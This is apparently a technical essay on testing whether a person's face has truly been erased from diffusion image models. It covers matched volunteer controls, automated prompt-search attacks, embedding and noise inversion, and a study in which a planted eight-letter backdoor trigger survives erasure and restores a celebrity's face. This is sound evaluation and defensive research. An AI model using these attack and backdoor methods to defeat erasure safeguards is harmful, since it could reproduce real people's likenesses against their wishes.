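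Xiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem by replacing the trained denoising network with one whose weights were random. They ran the usual inversion on 50 pictures of Taylor Swift, and the detector recognised her in 86% of the results. With an earlier version of their own method, it recognised her in 88%. This is possible because the starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture (16,384 in Stable Diffusion 1.4), so it can hold the whole picture. Their corrected method penalises paths on which the latents become far smaller than expected for the noise level, a sign that the picture is hidden in the starting noise. On the random network, the corrected method recovered Swift in 0% of attempts.

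That correction rules out a crude error, but a random network is a weak control because it can't draw faces at all. A trained model can draw many different faces, and photo editors use inversion because it can reproduce pictures the model didn't generate. The 94% for Swift after STEREO may therefore come partly from a general ability to draw faces, guided by 50 pictures of her. To find out how much, the testers would have to run the corrected method on somebody the trained model had never seen.

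*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) addresses the objection that inversion is too powerful for this purpose. When the researchers shuffled patches of a church picture, the model could reconstruct even the scrambled version. They reply that the scrambled picture needed a less likely starting noise and was reconstructed less accurately. That answer is reasonable, and it suggests that testers should record whether a face can be reconstructed, how easily, and how accurately.

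Fine-tuning on photos has the same weakness. Liu and Zhang trained erased models on pictures of the erased objects and took the objects' return as a sign that the knowledge had survived. A classifier recognised chain saws in 77.25% of the unedited model's pictures, in none after erasure with UCE, and in 98.5% after fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuned model outperformed the unedited one, the new pictures probably contributed to the recovery. Liu and Zhang also propose that a concept is not genuinely removed if small changes to the weights and the prompt can restore it. That criterion is too strict for people, because even a model that was never trained on pictures of P would fail it after a short training run on a few photos of P.

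Photos of P can influence a result even if the model never receives them. If a tester asks for 10,000 portraits of nobody in particular and compares them all with P's photo, one or two may pass as matches by chance. The tester can present such a portrait as a recovered likeness, but the resemblance came from the selection. An automatic search that keeps whichever prompt produces the closest match to P's photo does the same thing more efficiently.

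### The matched control

Ideally, a tester would run the same test for the same person on a model retrained without that person's images, but retraining is too expensive. The tester can instead keep the original model and run exactly the same test on a comparable person whom the model never saw. The result shows how much of a likeness the test itself can produce.

Suppose a test with five photos produces P's likeness in 45 of 50 attempts. If the same test produces the unseen person's likeness in 44 of 50, the photos explain nearly all of the success with P. If it does so in only 15 of 50, the model probably has an advantage with P's face that the photos don't explain.

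The control person must not appear in the model's training data. Someone with an old public social media account is unsuitable, because a web crawler may have collected their pictures. The safest choice is a volunteer who had no photos online before the developer collected its training data. For a model trained on billions of web pictures, the tester may have to rely on the volunteer's word and an image search, which is weaker evidence than checking the data.

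The volunteer should also match P in sex, age and origin, since face matchers make more mistakes with some groups than with others. The photos should be of similar quality too, because five studio portraits of an actor provide much more usable detail than five phone snapshots of a volunteer, and the tester could wrongly attribute the effect of that difference to the weights. It helps to use photos of P that are newer than the training data, so that the test doesn't measure whether the model memorised one famous portrait.

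The judge must be able to recognise both people. Xiang and colleagues counted recoveries with the GIPHY detector, which recognises only people on a fixed list. That detector is unsuitable here because an unseen volunteer would not be on the list and would score zero however good the likeness was.

One volunteer is not enough, because some faces are easier to reproduce than others. With 20 volunteers, the tester can see where P ranks among them. If the model had not seen P in training, P would have a 1 in 21 chance of ranking first, a little under 5%. P could also rank first because a famous sibling is in the training data.

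The tester should also run the test for P on the unedited model. If P is no easier to recover there than the volunteers are, the test cannot detect a face that the weights certainly held, and a pass on the edited model means nothing. This can happen when the test is too strong. If it recovers everybody in 50 of 50 attempts, P cannot score higher than the volunteers, and the tester should repeat it with fewer photos or less computation.

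A result far below the volunteers' is also suspicious. If the test recovers the volunteers in 80% of attempts and P in 5%, the edited model treats P's face differently from other unseen faces, which it can do only if the weights still contain something specific to P. The developer may be satisfied with this suppression, but the edit hasn't removed everything specific to P from the weights.

### The private person

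If P has never been famous, the training data probably contained too few captioned pictures to connect P's name with P's face. The model would then fail to draw P from the name even before the developer changed anything. ESD learns the face from the original model, so it would have nothing of P's to erase. The developer could still run ESD, test the name again, and truthfully report that the model doesn't draw P.

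The weights may still hold something about P, for example from holiday pictures with no name in the caption. A tester can hardly look for this without photos of P, so nearly every test of the weights needs matched controls. Volunteer controls are easier to find for an ordinary person than for a film star, whose photos are nearly all professional.

For most private people, the weights are a smaller risk than uploaded photos. Someone who wants a fake picture of a neighbour will upload a photo of the neighbour, and only the service can stop that.

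### What a service must know to protect P

A service can refuse uploads without knowing who P is. When OpenAI launched the video generator Sora 2 in 2025, it restricted all image uploads that showed a photorealistic person, according to its *Sora 2 System Card*. That rule protects P, but it also stops people from using their own photos. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes a later rule, from March 2026, under which users could upload images of people after attesting that those people had consented. The later rule relies on users being honest, and a user who wants to harm P has a reason to lie.

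When OpenAI launched image generation in ChatGPT, it chose an opt-out list for public figures. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, a post about the launch rules, explains that the company didn't want to judge who was "important enough" for protection. But to recognise P in an uploaded photo, the service needs something to compare it with, as well as a name.

That something is a face template, the list of numbers that a matcher computes from reference pictures. A service that blocks uploads of P but accepts those of other people has to hold P's template, or photos to make one from. P therefore has to hand over biometric data to get the protection. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about a filter for Spiderman, which must have learned what he looks like to block him. Even a developer that removed every trace of P from the weights would need to store P's template or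 photos to block these uploads.

YouTube offers enrolment of this kind, but uses it to search uploaded videos for altered or AI-generated faces, not to control any image generator's output. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that YouTube opened the scheme to members of its partner programme in October 2025 and to all creators aged 18 and over in May 2026, though not in every country. YouTube says on its help page that people enrol with a government identity document and a short video of their face, from which it makes the template. It keeps the template for up to three years after the person last signed in, or until they withdraw. To find enrolled faces, the system has to scan everyone else's too, including children's, and YouTube says it discards those scans immediately.

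Some of the people this data is meant to protect are worried about it. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used* reports that experts are concerned Google's privacy policy could allow it to use creators' biometrics later to train AI. YouTube replied that it doesn't use the data this way, and that the likeness detection tool "does require a visual reference to work".

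There is little public evidence of how well the scheme works. On its help page, YouTube calls it experimental and warns that it can miss altered videos and flag genuine footage, but gives no error rates. In September 2026 YouTube added voice matching. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes this as an extra layer meant to improve accuracy.

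Error rates matter more as a scheme grows. Suppose a service checks a million faces a day against 10,000 enrolled people, with a false match rate of 1 in a million. It would make 10 billion comparisons and about 10,000 false matches a day, an average of one per enrolled person. People can review one false match a day, but automatic blocking would be a serious nuisance for the strangers in those pictures. Rijo reports that since August 2026 a claim on YouTube can block a video completely, and that one ground for disputing a claim is that the claimed content doesn't appear in the video.

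Independent testers could measure such a scheme with volunteers. Half the volunteers would enrol, all would supply new photos, and the testers would count how many enrolled faces the service missed and how many unenrolled faces it blocked. The result would hold only for that service.

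## Searching for prompts that bring the person back

A tester with only a text box can look for P's face only by trying prompts. They can put P's name into a few fixed sentences, or run a program that writes thousands of prompts and uses the results to improve later ones. Many erased models pass the first test but fail the second, so a finding of no likeness means little without a description of the search.

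### Fixed sentences with the name

The standard celebrity test, introduced with MACE, uses fixed sentence templates. Farashah and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasing one, five or ten people at once. They put each name into five templates and generated pictures from each with several seeds. Every run produced 250 pictures from the names of erased people and 2,500 from the names of 100 people the model should still draw.

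The total stays at 250 pictures however many people are erased. Erasing only Melania Trump therefore left 250 pictures to judge by, while erasing ten people left 25 for each. This makes the run with one person much more informative for a claim about P.

The other 2,500 pictures test whether erasing some celebrities harms the model's ability to depict those it should retain. The detector recognised 89.8% of the retained celebrities in the unedited model. With the researchers' own method, it recognised 89.7% after one erasure and 82.6% after ten.

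Anyone can easily repeat this test, even on a hosted service. But if the developer trained the erasure on sentences very similar to the test prompts, a pass is little evidence that other wordings won't bring the person back.

### Varied and indirect wording

*A Concept is More Than a Word* proposes training erasure methods on varied prompts and also tests them that way. The researchers erased ten celebrities, including Margot Robbie and Elon Musk, then tested with 2,000 prompts at eight levels. The simplest prompts are little more than the name. Others add an action, a companion or a scene, and three levels ask for a close-up, half-length or full-length picture.

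The paper gives the average of its 0-to-4 resemblance ratings as a percentage, which is not a success rate. An average of 25% could mean that every picture got a 1 ("almost certainly not the same person"), or that a quarter of them were perfect likenesses and the rest got a 0.

| Erasure method | Average resemblance, trained on the name | Average resemblance, trained on varied prompts |
|---|---|---|
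| UCE | 4.48% | 2.83% |
| ESD | 11.78% | 5.50% |
| ACE | 29.45% | 13.53% |

With the simplest prompts, ESD and two other methods did better when trained on the name alone. As the prompts became more detailed, these versions got markedly worse and the versions trained on varied prompts overtook them, so a tester who typed only the name would have preferred the weaker erasure.

Every example prompt that *A Concept is More Than a Word* gives for the celebrities contains the name. The researchers tested descriptions without the name only on Mario, the video game character. After a method called AP erased him, the images' average resemblance to him was 12.70% over 1,000 prompts, most of which named him. When the prompts described his looks and his world without naming him, the average rose to 38.13%. Training on varied prompts lowered it only to 33.75%.

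The Mario result is hard to interpret because the description lists his clothes and moustache, and a model could assemble him from those details. Prompts that identify P by an office P has held or a film role are better evidence because, like the plain name, they don't describe the face. The captions under P's published photos are a good source of such prompts.

Even small additions to a prompt can defeat an erasure. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, and generated four pictures from each. The unedited model drew the requested object about 92% of the time. After erasure by each of six methods, the erased object still appeared in roughly 23% to 34% of the pictures whose prompts asked for it. When the researchers erased a whole category, such as vehicles,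 prompts for its members still produced them more than 80% of the time in six categories. The study left out people, so these rates don't carry over to P, but the prompts were ordinary words in a fixed order and took no searching to find.

### Letting a program search

An automatic search treats the problem as optimisation:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in Y} S(y)$$

Y is the set of prompts the program may try, and S(y) scores how close prompt y comes to bringing back the erased person. The program may write a whole prompt or only add a few word fragments to an existing one.

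How the program can score a prompt depends on the tester's access. Through a public interface, it can only generate a picture and have a face matcher compare it with P. This is slow, and as long as every picture shows somebody else, the scores do little to guide the search. With access to the text encoder, the program can compare embeddings without generating a picture. With all the weights, it can use the network's noise estimates and calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the prompt's embedding would change the score.

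*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) divides these searches into white-box attacks, which use gradients or internal signals, and black-box attacks, which only query the model. Researchers don't use the labels consistently. *Erased but Exploitable* (2026) classifies Ring-A-Bell as a black-box attack even though it needs the erased model's text encoder, which a hosted service doesn't provide. A test report should therefore list exactly what the tester had access to.

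Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, both published in 2024, became the usual benchmarks. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts whose embeddings reactivate the erased concept. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the full weights and changes a prompt step by step until the erased model's output comes close to a target. It restarts for every target and often needs thousands of steps to find one working prompt.

Farashah and colleagues ran both attacks on models from which they had erased ten celebrities. They judged 50 pictures per erasure method for UnlearnDiffAtk and 250 for Ring-A-Bell (50 prompts with five seeds each). The table shows how often the GIPHY detector recognised the erased person.

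| Erasure method | Ring-A-Bell (250 pictures) | UnlearnDiffAtk (50 pictures) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 16% | 92% |
| UCE | 8.4% | 76% |
| GLoCE | 14% | 38% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 6% |
| DES | 1.2% | 6% |
| TEA | 0.8% | 4% |

Testing with fixed prompts alone can be misleading. In the plain test with the same ten people, the detector recognised the erased person in only 5.2% of GLoCE's pictures, but UnlearnDiffAtk raised that to 38%. The choice of attack matters just as much, since UCE looks fairly safe under Ring-A-Bell but plainly fails under UnlearnDiffAtk.

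The differences among the bottom three methods are too small to rank them, because 4% and 6% of 50 pictures are two and three pictures. There were also only about five pictures per erased person. All three methods edit the text encoder, which every prompt has to pass through, so they should do best on tests that search for prompts. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence that the rest of the network can no longer draw the face.

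### A language model that learns to search

*ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the prompts. The language model tries a prompt, receives a score based on the image model's noise estimates, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

The program takes a reference picture of the erased thing and mixes in noise that it has recorded. The erased model then estimates that noise twice, with the candidate prompt y and with an empty prompt. The reward is the reduction in error that the prompt brings, averaged over K noise levels:

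$$R(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k}, \varnothing, t_k)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_{t_k}, y, t_k)\rVert^2\right)$$

This works because the image model learned in training to use captions when estimating noise. If a prompt lowers its error on this picture, the model still connects those words with something in the picture. For example, if the average error were 0.30 with the empty prompt, 0.29 with one candidate and 0.25 with another, the rewards would be 0.01 and 0.05, and the language model would learn to write more prompts like the second.

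The language model writes eight prompts at a time, and training favours those that score above the group's average. One version trains on a single reference picture for up to 1,000 steps and stops as soon as a prompt works. Another trains on the whole set of pictures, which takes longer at the start but lets it write new prompts without a fresh search each time. Both versions need the image model's noise estimates, which in practice means having its weights, but they don't need its gradients.

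Kolton and colleagues mention identities in their abstract, but their results cover nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object. The table gives success rates for the single-picture version and the two older attacks, with 50 prompts for each object. AdvUnlearn is an erasure method that generates attack prompts during training and trains the model to resist them.

| Erased concept and method | Unaltered prompts | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReLAPSe |
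|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ESD | 21.1% | 49.2% | 80.2% | 100% |
| Nudity, AdvUnlearn | 21.1% | 2.8% | 21.1% | 93.7% |
| Van Gogh, ESD | 2% | 0% | 36% | 44% |
| Van Gogh, AdvUnlearn | 2% | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Church, ESD | 14% | 2% | 66% | 96% |
| Church, AdvUnlearn | 6% | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| Parachute, ESD | 4% | 6% | 48% | 98% |
| Parachute, AdvUnlearn | 14% | 0% | 12% | 94% |

The comparison is not quite fair to the older attacks, whose figures come from an earlier paper. Kolton and colleagues sampled several prompts for each case and counted a success if any of them worked. Repeated attempts alone can greatly raise a success rate. An attack that works 8% of the time has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries. This matters for deciding which attack is better, but much less for deciding whether a model can still draw something, because a user can try several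 times too.

Some successful prompts may also be quite ordinary. In the paper's parachute example, the language model kept the word "parachute" and described the scene more fully.

Using this method on a person would create a problem that doesn't arise with churches. A photo of P at a lectern also contains a suit, a microphone and a flag, and a prompt that describes these lowers the error even if it does nothing to reproduce P's face. The reward can therefore rise while the pictures still show a stranger, so a separate judge has to check whether they show P.

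A photo of P guides the search, so the prompt it finds may carry some detail from the photo. This is less of a problem than in latent inversion, because a short prompt can hold far less detail about a face than a starting noise can. The tester should still run the same search on volunteers whose photos were not in the model's training data. If the prompt found for P gives sharp likenesses of P with new seeds, and the volunteers' prompts don't give likenesses of them, the weights almost certainly contain information about P.

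### When the search finds nothing

A developer whose search fails will probably argue like this:

1. If any prompt made the model draw P, our search would have found one.
2. Our search found none.
3. Therefore no prompt makes the model draw P.

The reasoning is valid, so everything depends on whether the search was good enough to justify the opening claim.

Nobody can try every prompt, so testers assume that any prompt that draws P will have something to do with P, such as the name, an office or a famous event. They search among prompts related to these, but even there they can miss a lot, as the study by Saha and colleagues showed with adjectives for objects. A program that only adds fragments to a sentence containing P's name will never try most descriptions that leave out the name.

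**Strength.** A well-known attack can recover an erased concept less often than unaltered prompts do. After ESD had erased churches, unaltered prompts still produced a church 14% of the time, but Ring-A-Bell's prompts did so only 2% of the time. A tester should therefore first try the search on a model whose erasure is known to be weak. UnlearnDiffAtk passes that check for celebrities, since it recovered them in 46 of 50 pictures after ESD. A broken search therefore doesn't explain why it succeeded only twice in 50 against TEA.

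Developers of erasure methods read about published attacks and train against them. AdvUnlearn resists UnlearnDiffAtk well, but a later attack, ReLAPSe, defeats it on nudity, style and objects. This suggests that AdvUnlearn blocks one kind of prompt more than it removes the concepts those prompts were meant to recover. Testers can guard against this by choosing at least one attack after the developer has fixed the weights, and by not announcing it beforehand.

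Even a perfect search would show only that no prompt brings the person back. Xiang and colleagues chose the starting noise instead, and recovered faces that none of their text attacks had recovered.

### A trigger planted before the erasure

*Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, provides the clearest counterexample. The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden link between a harmless-looking trigger and a celebrity's face, and then used an erasure method developed by others to remove the celebrity. In this scenario the developer is honest, but an attacker has altered the model, or some of its training data, before the developer applies the erasure.

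The researchers planted the link in four places: the training data, the text encoder, the cross-attention layers and the whole denoising network. The link was generally hardest to remove when planted in the whole denoising network. To plant it there, they trained a copy of the model until its noise estimate for the trigger matched the original model's estimate for the celebrity's name. Two further terms in the training objective kept the model's behaviour the same for other people and for the empty prompt.

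The trigger was a meaningless string of eight letters. Before any erasure, it produced the right celebrity in 91.84% of pictures from the deeply altered models, almost exactly as often as the name did. It never produced the celebrity in models without the backdoor.

They then applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of ten celebrities, they generated 250 pictures from the name and 250 from the trigger. These are the average recognition rates for the deepest variant:

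| Erasure method | Prompted with the name | Prompted with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.08% | 82.48% |
| RECE | 8.76% | 79.72% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.08% | 57.08% |
| ESD | 2.40% | 55.04% |
| MACE | 7.36% | 49.16% |
| Receler | 0.08% | 18.96% |

RECE, AdvUnlearn and Receler all search for inputs that bring the concept back while they erase it, but all three missed the trigger. Receler came closest to removing it, but the detector then recognised only about two-thirds of the celebrities the model was supposed to keep.

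An attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the model, and can instead plant the trigger in its training data. To test this, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion further on a collection in which 1% of the pictures paired the celebrity's face with the trigger. The trigger still worked 80.16% of the time after erasure with RECE, but AdvUnlearn removed it completely. Reaching 1% of a collection as big as LAION-400M would take four million planted pictures, so the attack is more plausible against a developer who adapts an existing model on a smaller collection.

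The UCE model would probably pass an ordinary prompt test, since P's name produces a likeness in only about one in 50 pictures. Varying the wording doesn't help, because no description of P contains the trigger. The trigger is one of about 53 trillion possible strings of eight upper- and lower-case letters, and trying them all at one per second would take 1.7 million years. An automatic search may have nothing to guide it, because a string that is almost right may produce no likeness. A run of prompts that produce no likeness limits the success rate only for prompts chosen in the same way, and a tester who writes sensible prompts will never choose the trigger.

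A strong search with access to the weights might still find a different input that produces P's face. That would show that the weights contain P's likeness, but the search could still miss the trigger.

The trigger can look ordinary. Before erasure, an invented full name or a number worked about as well as the random letters, but an invisible character worked less well.

This is also unusually clear evidence of suppression, because the trigger is arbitrary and the tester supplies no photo when generating the pictures, so the face must come from the weights.

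On Stable Diffusion 2.1, where only three of the erasure methods worked, the trigger brought the celebrity back in 86.80% of pictures after UCE, 71.32% after ESD and 91.20% after RECE. The attack was sometimes easier to notice on this model because the plain name also produced the celebrity in 26% of pictures after UCE and 34% after RECE, compared with about 2% or less in models without the backdoor. A routine test would have shown that the erasure had failed, but not why. On FLUX, the researchers tested the attack only for nudity.

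How much P should worry depends on where the model came from. A developer who controlled the training data and weights throughout has good reason to think nobody planted a backdoor, but a company that downloaded its model from a public site has less. Braun and colleagues found that comparing the weights with those of a clean copy exposed the cross-attention backdoor quite clearly, but the deepest backdoor was harder to spot. An existing detector could separate prompts containing the trigger from ordinary ones fairly well, but it works only once somebody types the trigger.

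Braun and colleagues also suggest planting backdoors to test erasure methods. A developer could plant a trigger for P in a copy of the original model, erase P from the copy in the usual way and see whether the trigger still works. If it does, the method stops P's name from producing P's face but leaves the model able to depict it. The same copy can test the people searching for prompts that bring P back. Someone gives them the copy without revealing the trigger and counts how often they succeed.

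## Inverting embeddings and starting noise

A tester who has the model's weights can look for P's face without using words. A prompt reaches the denoising network as embeddings, and every picture starts from noise. The tester can calculate either of these from photos of P and feed it in directly, using textual inversion for the embedding or latent inversion for the starting noise. Both methods bring back celebrities whom an erased model no longer draws by name, but the results are hard to interpret because both methods start from pictures of the target person.

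### Learning a word for a face

Textual inversion began as a way for users to put their own subjects into generated pictures. The tester invents a word and gives it an embedding v, which can start out as the embedding of "person". A program then repeats three steps thousands of times:

1. It picks a photo of P, compresses it into a latent and mixes in random noise.
2. The network estimates that noise, given a caption that contains the invented word.
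3. The program works out which small change to v would have made the estimate more accurate, and makes that change.

The objective is the one that trained the model in the first place, except that the weights θ stay frozen and only v changes:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c(v), t) \rVert^2$$

Here c(v) is the encoded caption with the invented word in it. The error falls as v comes to stand for whatever the photos have in common. That should be P's face, but if P wears the same glasses in every photo, v will encode the glasses too. The tester can then use the invented word in ordinary prompts, with new seeds, and check whether the pictures show P.

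### Concept Inversion

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* applied this to seven erasure methods and called the attack Concept Inversion. These were all the erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that the researchers knew of in September 2023. They assumed that the attacker has the model's weights but doesn't change them, knows which erasure method the developer used, and can find pictures of the person with an image search.

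To test real people, they used Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, with 25 photos and 5,000 training steps for each. They generated 500 pictures from each name and 500 from each learned word, and counted how often the GIPHY detector recognised the actor. The table averages the results for the two actors. Before erasure, the detector recognised the actor in 90.9% of the pictures generated from the names alone.

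| Erasure method | Recognised, prompted with the name | Recognised, prompted with the learned word |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.0% | 62.3% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.3% | 47.0% |
| ESD | 0.4% | 60.7% |
| Ablating Concepts | 1.9% | 76.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 4.8% | 67.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 5.0% | 72.3% |
| Negative Prompt | 44.7% | 73.2% |

Across the seven methods, the average rose from about 8% to about two-thirds. Safe Latent Diffusion and Negative Prompt are useful for comparison because they don't edit the weights and only steer each generation away from the unwanted concept. These models therefore certainly still held both actors' faces. The search recovered the actors from them in 72% to 73% of pictures, not much more often than from most of the models with edited weights.

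Negative Prompt also shows how this test can fail. Ordinary textual inversion didn't work against it until the researchers rewrote the objective so that the learned word counteracted the steering. A tester who ran only the standard version would have passed the model even though its weights were unchanged.

Later erasure methods resist textual inversion much better. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu and colleagues ran it on ten objects and three artistic styles. A classifier recognised the erased object or style in 71.2% of pictures after UCE, 65.9% after ESD-x and 31.8% after ESD-u, but in only 6.3% after STEREO, which trains against embeddings of this kind. The figure was 0.6% after plain gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at the unwanted concept. The STEREO and gradient ascent models had also lost some general ability. The classifier recognised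 unrelated things in about 52% to 53% of their pictures, compared with 75% for UCE. A damaged model may fail to draw P because it has become bad at drawing people.

### Running the model backwards

Latent inversion relies on DDIM sampling, which adds no new randomness after the start, so a given starting noise and prompt always lead to the same picture. The tester compresses a picture of P into a latent, then runs the denoising steps in reverse, from the clean latent to pure noise. Running the model forwards from that noise should return the picture.

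Each reverse step has to satisfy

$$z_t = C_1\, z_{t-1} + C_2\, \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$$

where z_{t−1} is the cleaner latent, which the program already has, and z_t is the noisier one it wants. C₁ and C₂ are fixed numbers for each step. The difficulty is that z_t appears on both sides, because the network can estimate the noise in z_t only once the program knows z_t. The usual shortcut is to use the network's estimate for z_{t−1} instead.

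As an invented example with single numbers, suppose C₁ = 0.9, C₂ = 0.5 and z_{t−1} = 1, and the network always estimates the noise as 0.4 times its input. The shortcut gives 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.1. The exact answer is 1.125, because 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.125 = 1.125. An error like this at each of 50 steps can be enough to lose a face from the reconstructed image.

### How likely the recovered noise is

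*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* used latent inversion to test nine erasure methods on six concepts, none of them a person: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). The researchers reasoned that if a model had lost a concept, no likely starting noise should produce a good picture of it. They found likely noise that did so for every method and concept. The reconstructions were close to the originals, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of at least 25 decibels.

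They measured likelihood by how well a starting noise, or seed vector, fits the random distribution from which the model normally starts. The paper's appendix gives the formula, which for this distribution comes to

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log(2\pi) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$$

A lower score means a more likely vector. The number of entries, k, is 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, and ordinary random noise scores about 23,200. Since k is fixed, the score depends only on the vector's magnitude. A vector of zeros gets the best possible score, about 15,000, but produces a poor picture, so the researchers used the scores only for comparison. They inverted a set of ordinary photos with the same model and divided the erased pictures' distance from random noise by the ordinary photos' distance. A ratio of 1 means the erased pictures are as likely as the ordinary photos. The highest ratio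 was 2.49, for parachutes after ESD, and many ratios were close to those of the unedited model.

The recovered seeds are therefore about as likely as the seeds recovered from other pictures, but both are very unlikely to come up in normal use. For a model from which the EraseDiff method had removed nudity, the recovered seeds scored about 24,400 on average for the nude pictures and 24,900 for the ordinary photos. Random noise averaged 23,300, with a standard deviation of 91. Both groups are more than ten standard deviations above the average for random noise, so a user who just keeps changing the seed will practically never get one.

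The researchers also started the search from unrelated photos and found at least ten widely separated seeds for each picture they tried, so a developer can't fix the problem by blocking one seed. But this result also shows how flexible inversion is, since it reached the same picture from almost any starting point.

The paper counts a picture as remembered if the model can generate it, whether the model was trained on that picture or is only generalising from others. By that definition, a model trained without any pictures of P still remembers P if it can reproduce P's passport photo. The definition suits a claim about what the model can draw, but it gives the wrong answer for a claim that the weights hold nothing about P.

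### Three celebrities without any text

Xiang and colleagues pointed out in March 2026 that text interferes with inversion. If the tester supplies the erased name during the reverse steps, the edit blocks the reconstruction. An empty prompt avoids this, but the errors from the shortcut build up. Their method, TINA, therefore starts each step with the shortcut and then adjusts z_t, up to 25 times, until the two sides of the equation agree. They called a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge had survived.

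In August 2026, Xiang and colleagues undid that claim themselves with the untrained network that reproduced Taylor Swift from her pictures. Their corrected method, TINA+, checks the squared length of each latent on the way to pure noise. Its expected value is

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\, \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1 - \bar\alpha_t)\, D$$

Here z₀ is the clean latent, D is the number of entries, and ᾱ_t falls from 1 to nearly 0 as noise replaces the picture. Near the end, the expected squared length is therefore about 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 181. TINA+ applies a penalty only if the squared length is more than ten standard deviations below this, or under roughly 14,600. It also skips the first tenth of the reverse steps by adding noise to the picture directly. On the untrained network, Swift was still recognisable in 60% of attempts with this change alone, and adding the penalty reduced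 that to zero.

The table compares TINA+ with the best of five prompt searches on models from which ESD or STEREO had erased a celebrity.

| Person | ESD, best prompt attack | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, best prompt attack | STEREO, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor Swift | 98% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Elon Musk | 100% | 98% | 0% | 46% |
| Adam Lambert | 92% | 94% | 0% | 64% |

After ESD, inversion adds almost nothing, because a good prompt search already recovers all three people.

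The researchers generated the 50 target pictures for each person with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept only those in which the GIPHY detector recognised the celebrity. The experiment therefore tests whether an edited copy of a model can reproduce pictures that the model generated before the edit, which is probably easier than reproducing a press photo. The test can't be repeated exactly on an unseen volunteer, because the original model can't generate the volunteer's likeness from a name and so can't supply the target pictures.

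The method also worked on PixArt, which uses a transformer instead of the network design in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, and TINA+ brought them back in 42 of 50 attempts. They did not test whether it could bring back an erased person on that model.

### Prompts, embeddings and noise compared

The results so far come from papers that used different concepts and judges, but *M-ErasureBench* tested all three kinds of input in the same way. It used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the erasure methods ESD, UCE and Receler, the last of which trains against attack prompts. The erased concepts were ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The table gives the share of pictures in which an object detector found the erased object. The unedited model scored 96.1% with plain prompts.

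| What the tester feeds in | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Noise inverted on the unedited model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Noise inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

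Embeddings learned on a model erased with Receler bring the erased object back in more than half of the images, and inverted noise brings it back in nearly all of them. A tester who used only prompts would think the model looked safe, since Ring-A-Bell recovers the object no more often than plain wording does.

An embedding learned on the unedited model works much less well than one learned on the erased model itself. A tester who can feed in embeddings but doesn't have the edited weights has to learn them on the published original, and so could pass a model that fails badly once the weights are available. Adding slight random noise to the reference pictures before learning the embedding raised the success rate of this weaker attack from 41.2% to 74.0% for ESD and from 35.7% to 54.2% for UCE.

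UCE reaches 95.2% with noise from the unedited model because it changes only the matrices that process words. With an empty prompt, the edited model behaves almost exactly like the original, so noise that produces an aeroplane in the original also produces one in the edited model. A tester could predict this from the design of the edit without running any inversion.

The benchmark paper also proposes a defence that finds where the erased object is forming in the partly generated image and replaces that region with fresh noise. When the starting noise came from inversion on the erased model, the defence reduced the recovery rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. The defence doesn't change the weights, so a large change in the recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean that the information stored in them has changed.

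### Did the face come from the photo?

A developer who has erased P can fairly object that the tester's photos supplied the face, and that any model able to draw faces could reproduce P from an input derived from them.

An embedding or a starting noise can hold enough information to specify a face. Face matchers tell people apart with a few hundred numbers, while an embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 and the starting noise has more than twenty times as many. Researchers who use inversion for other purposes assume this capacity. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that inversion can compress the object, style or concept in a picture into the noise or the embedding. M-ErasureBench describes inverted noise as inherently preserving information about the concept.

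An experiment by Lu and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on how much of the picture the tester supplies. They had the unedited model begin a picture of the erased thing and the erased model finish it. When the unedited model did the first 5 of the 50 steps, a classifier recognised the erased thing in 3.2% of STEREO's pictures. When it did the first 10, the figure was 21.2%, with the same weights.

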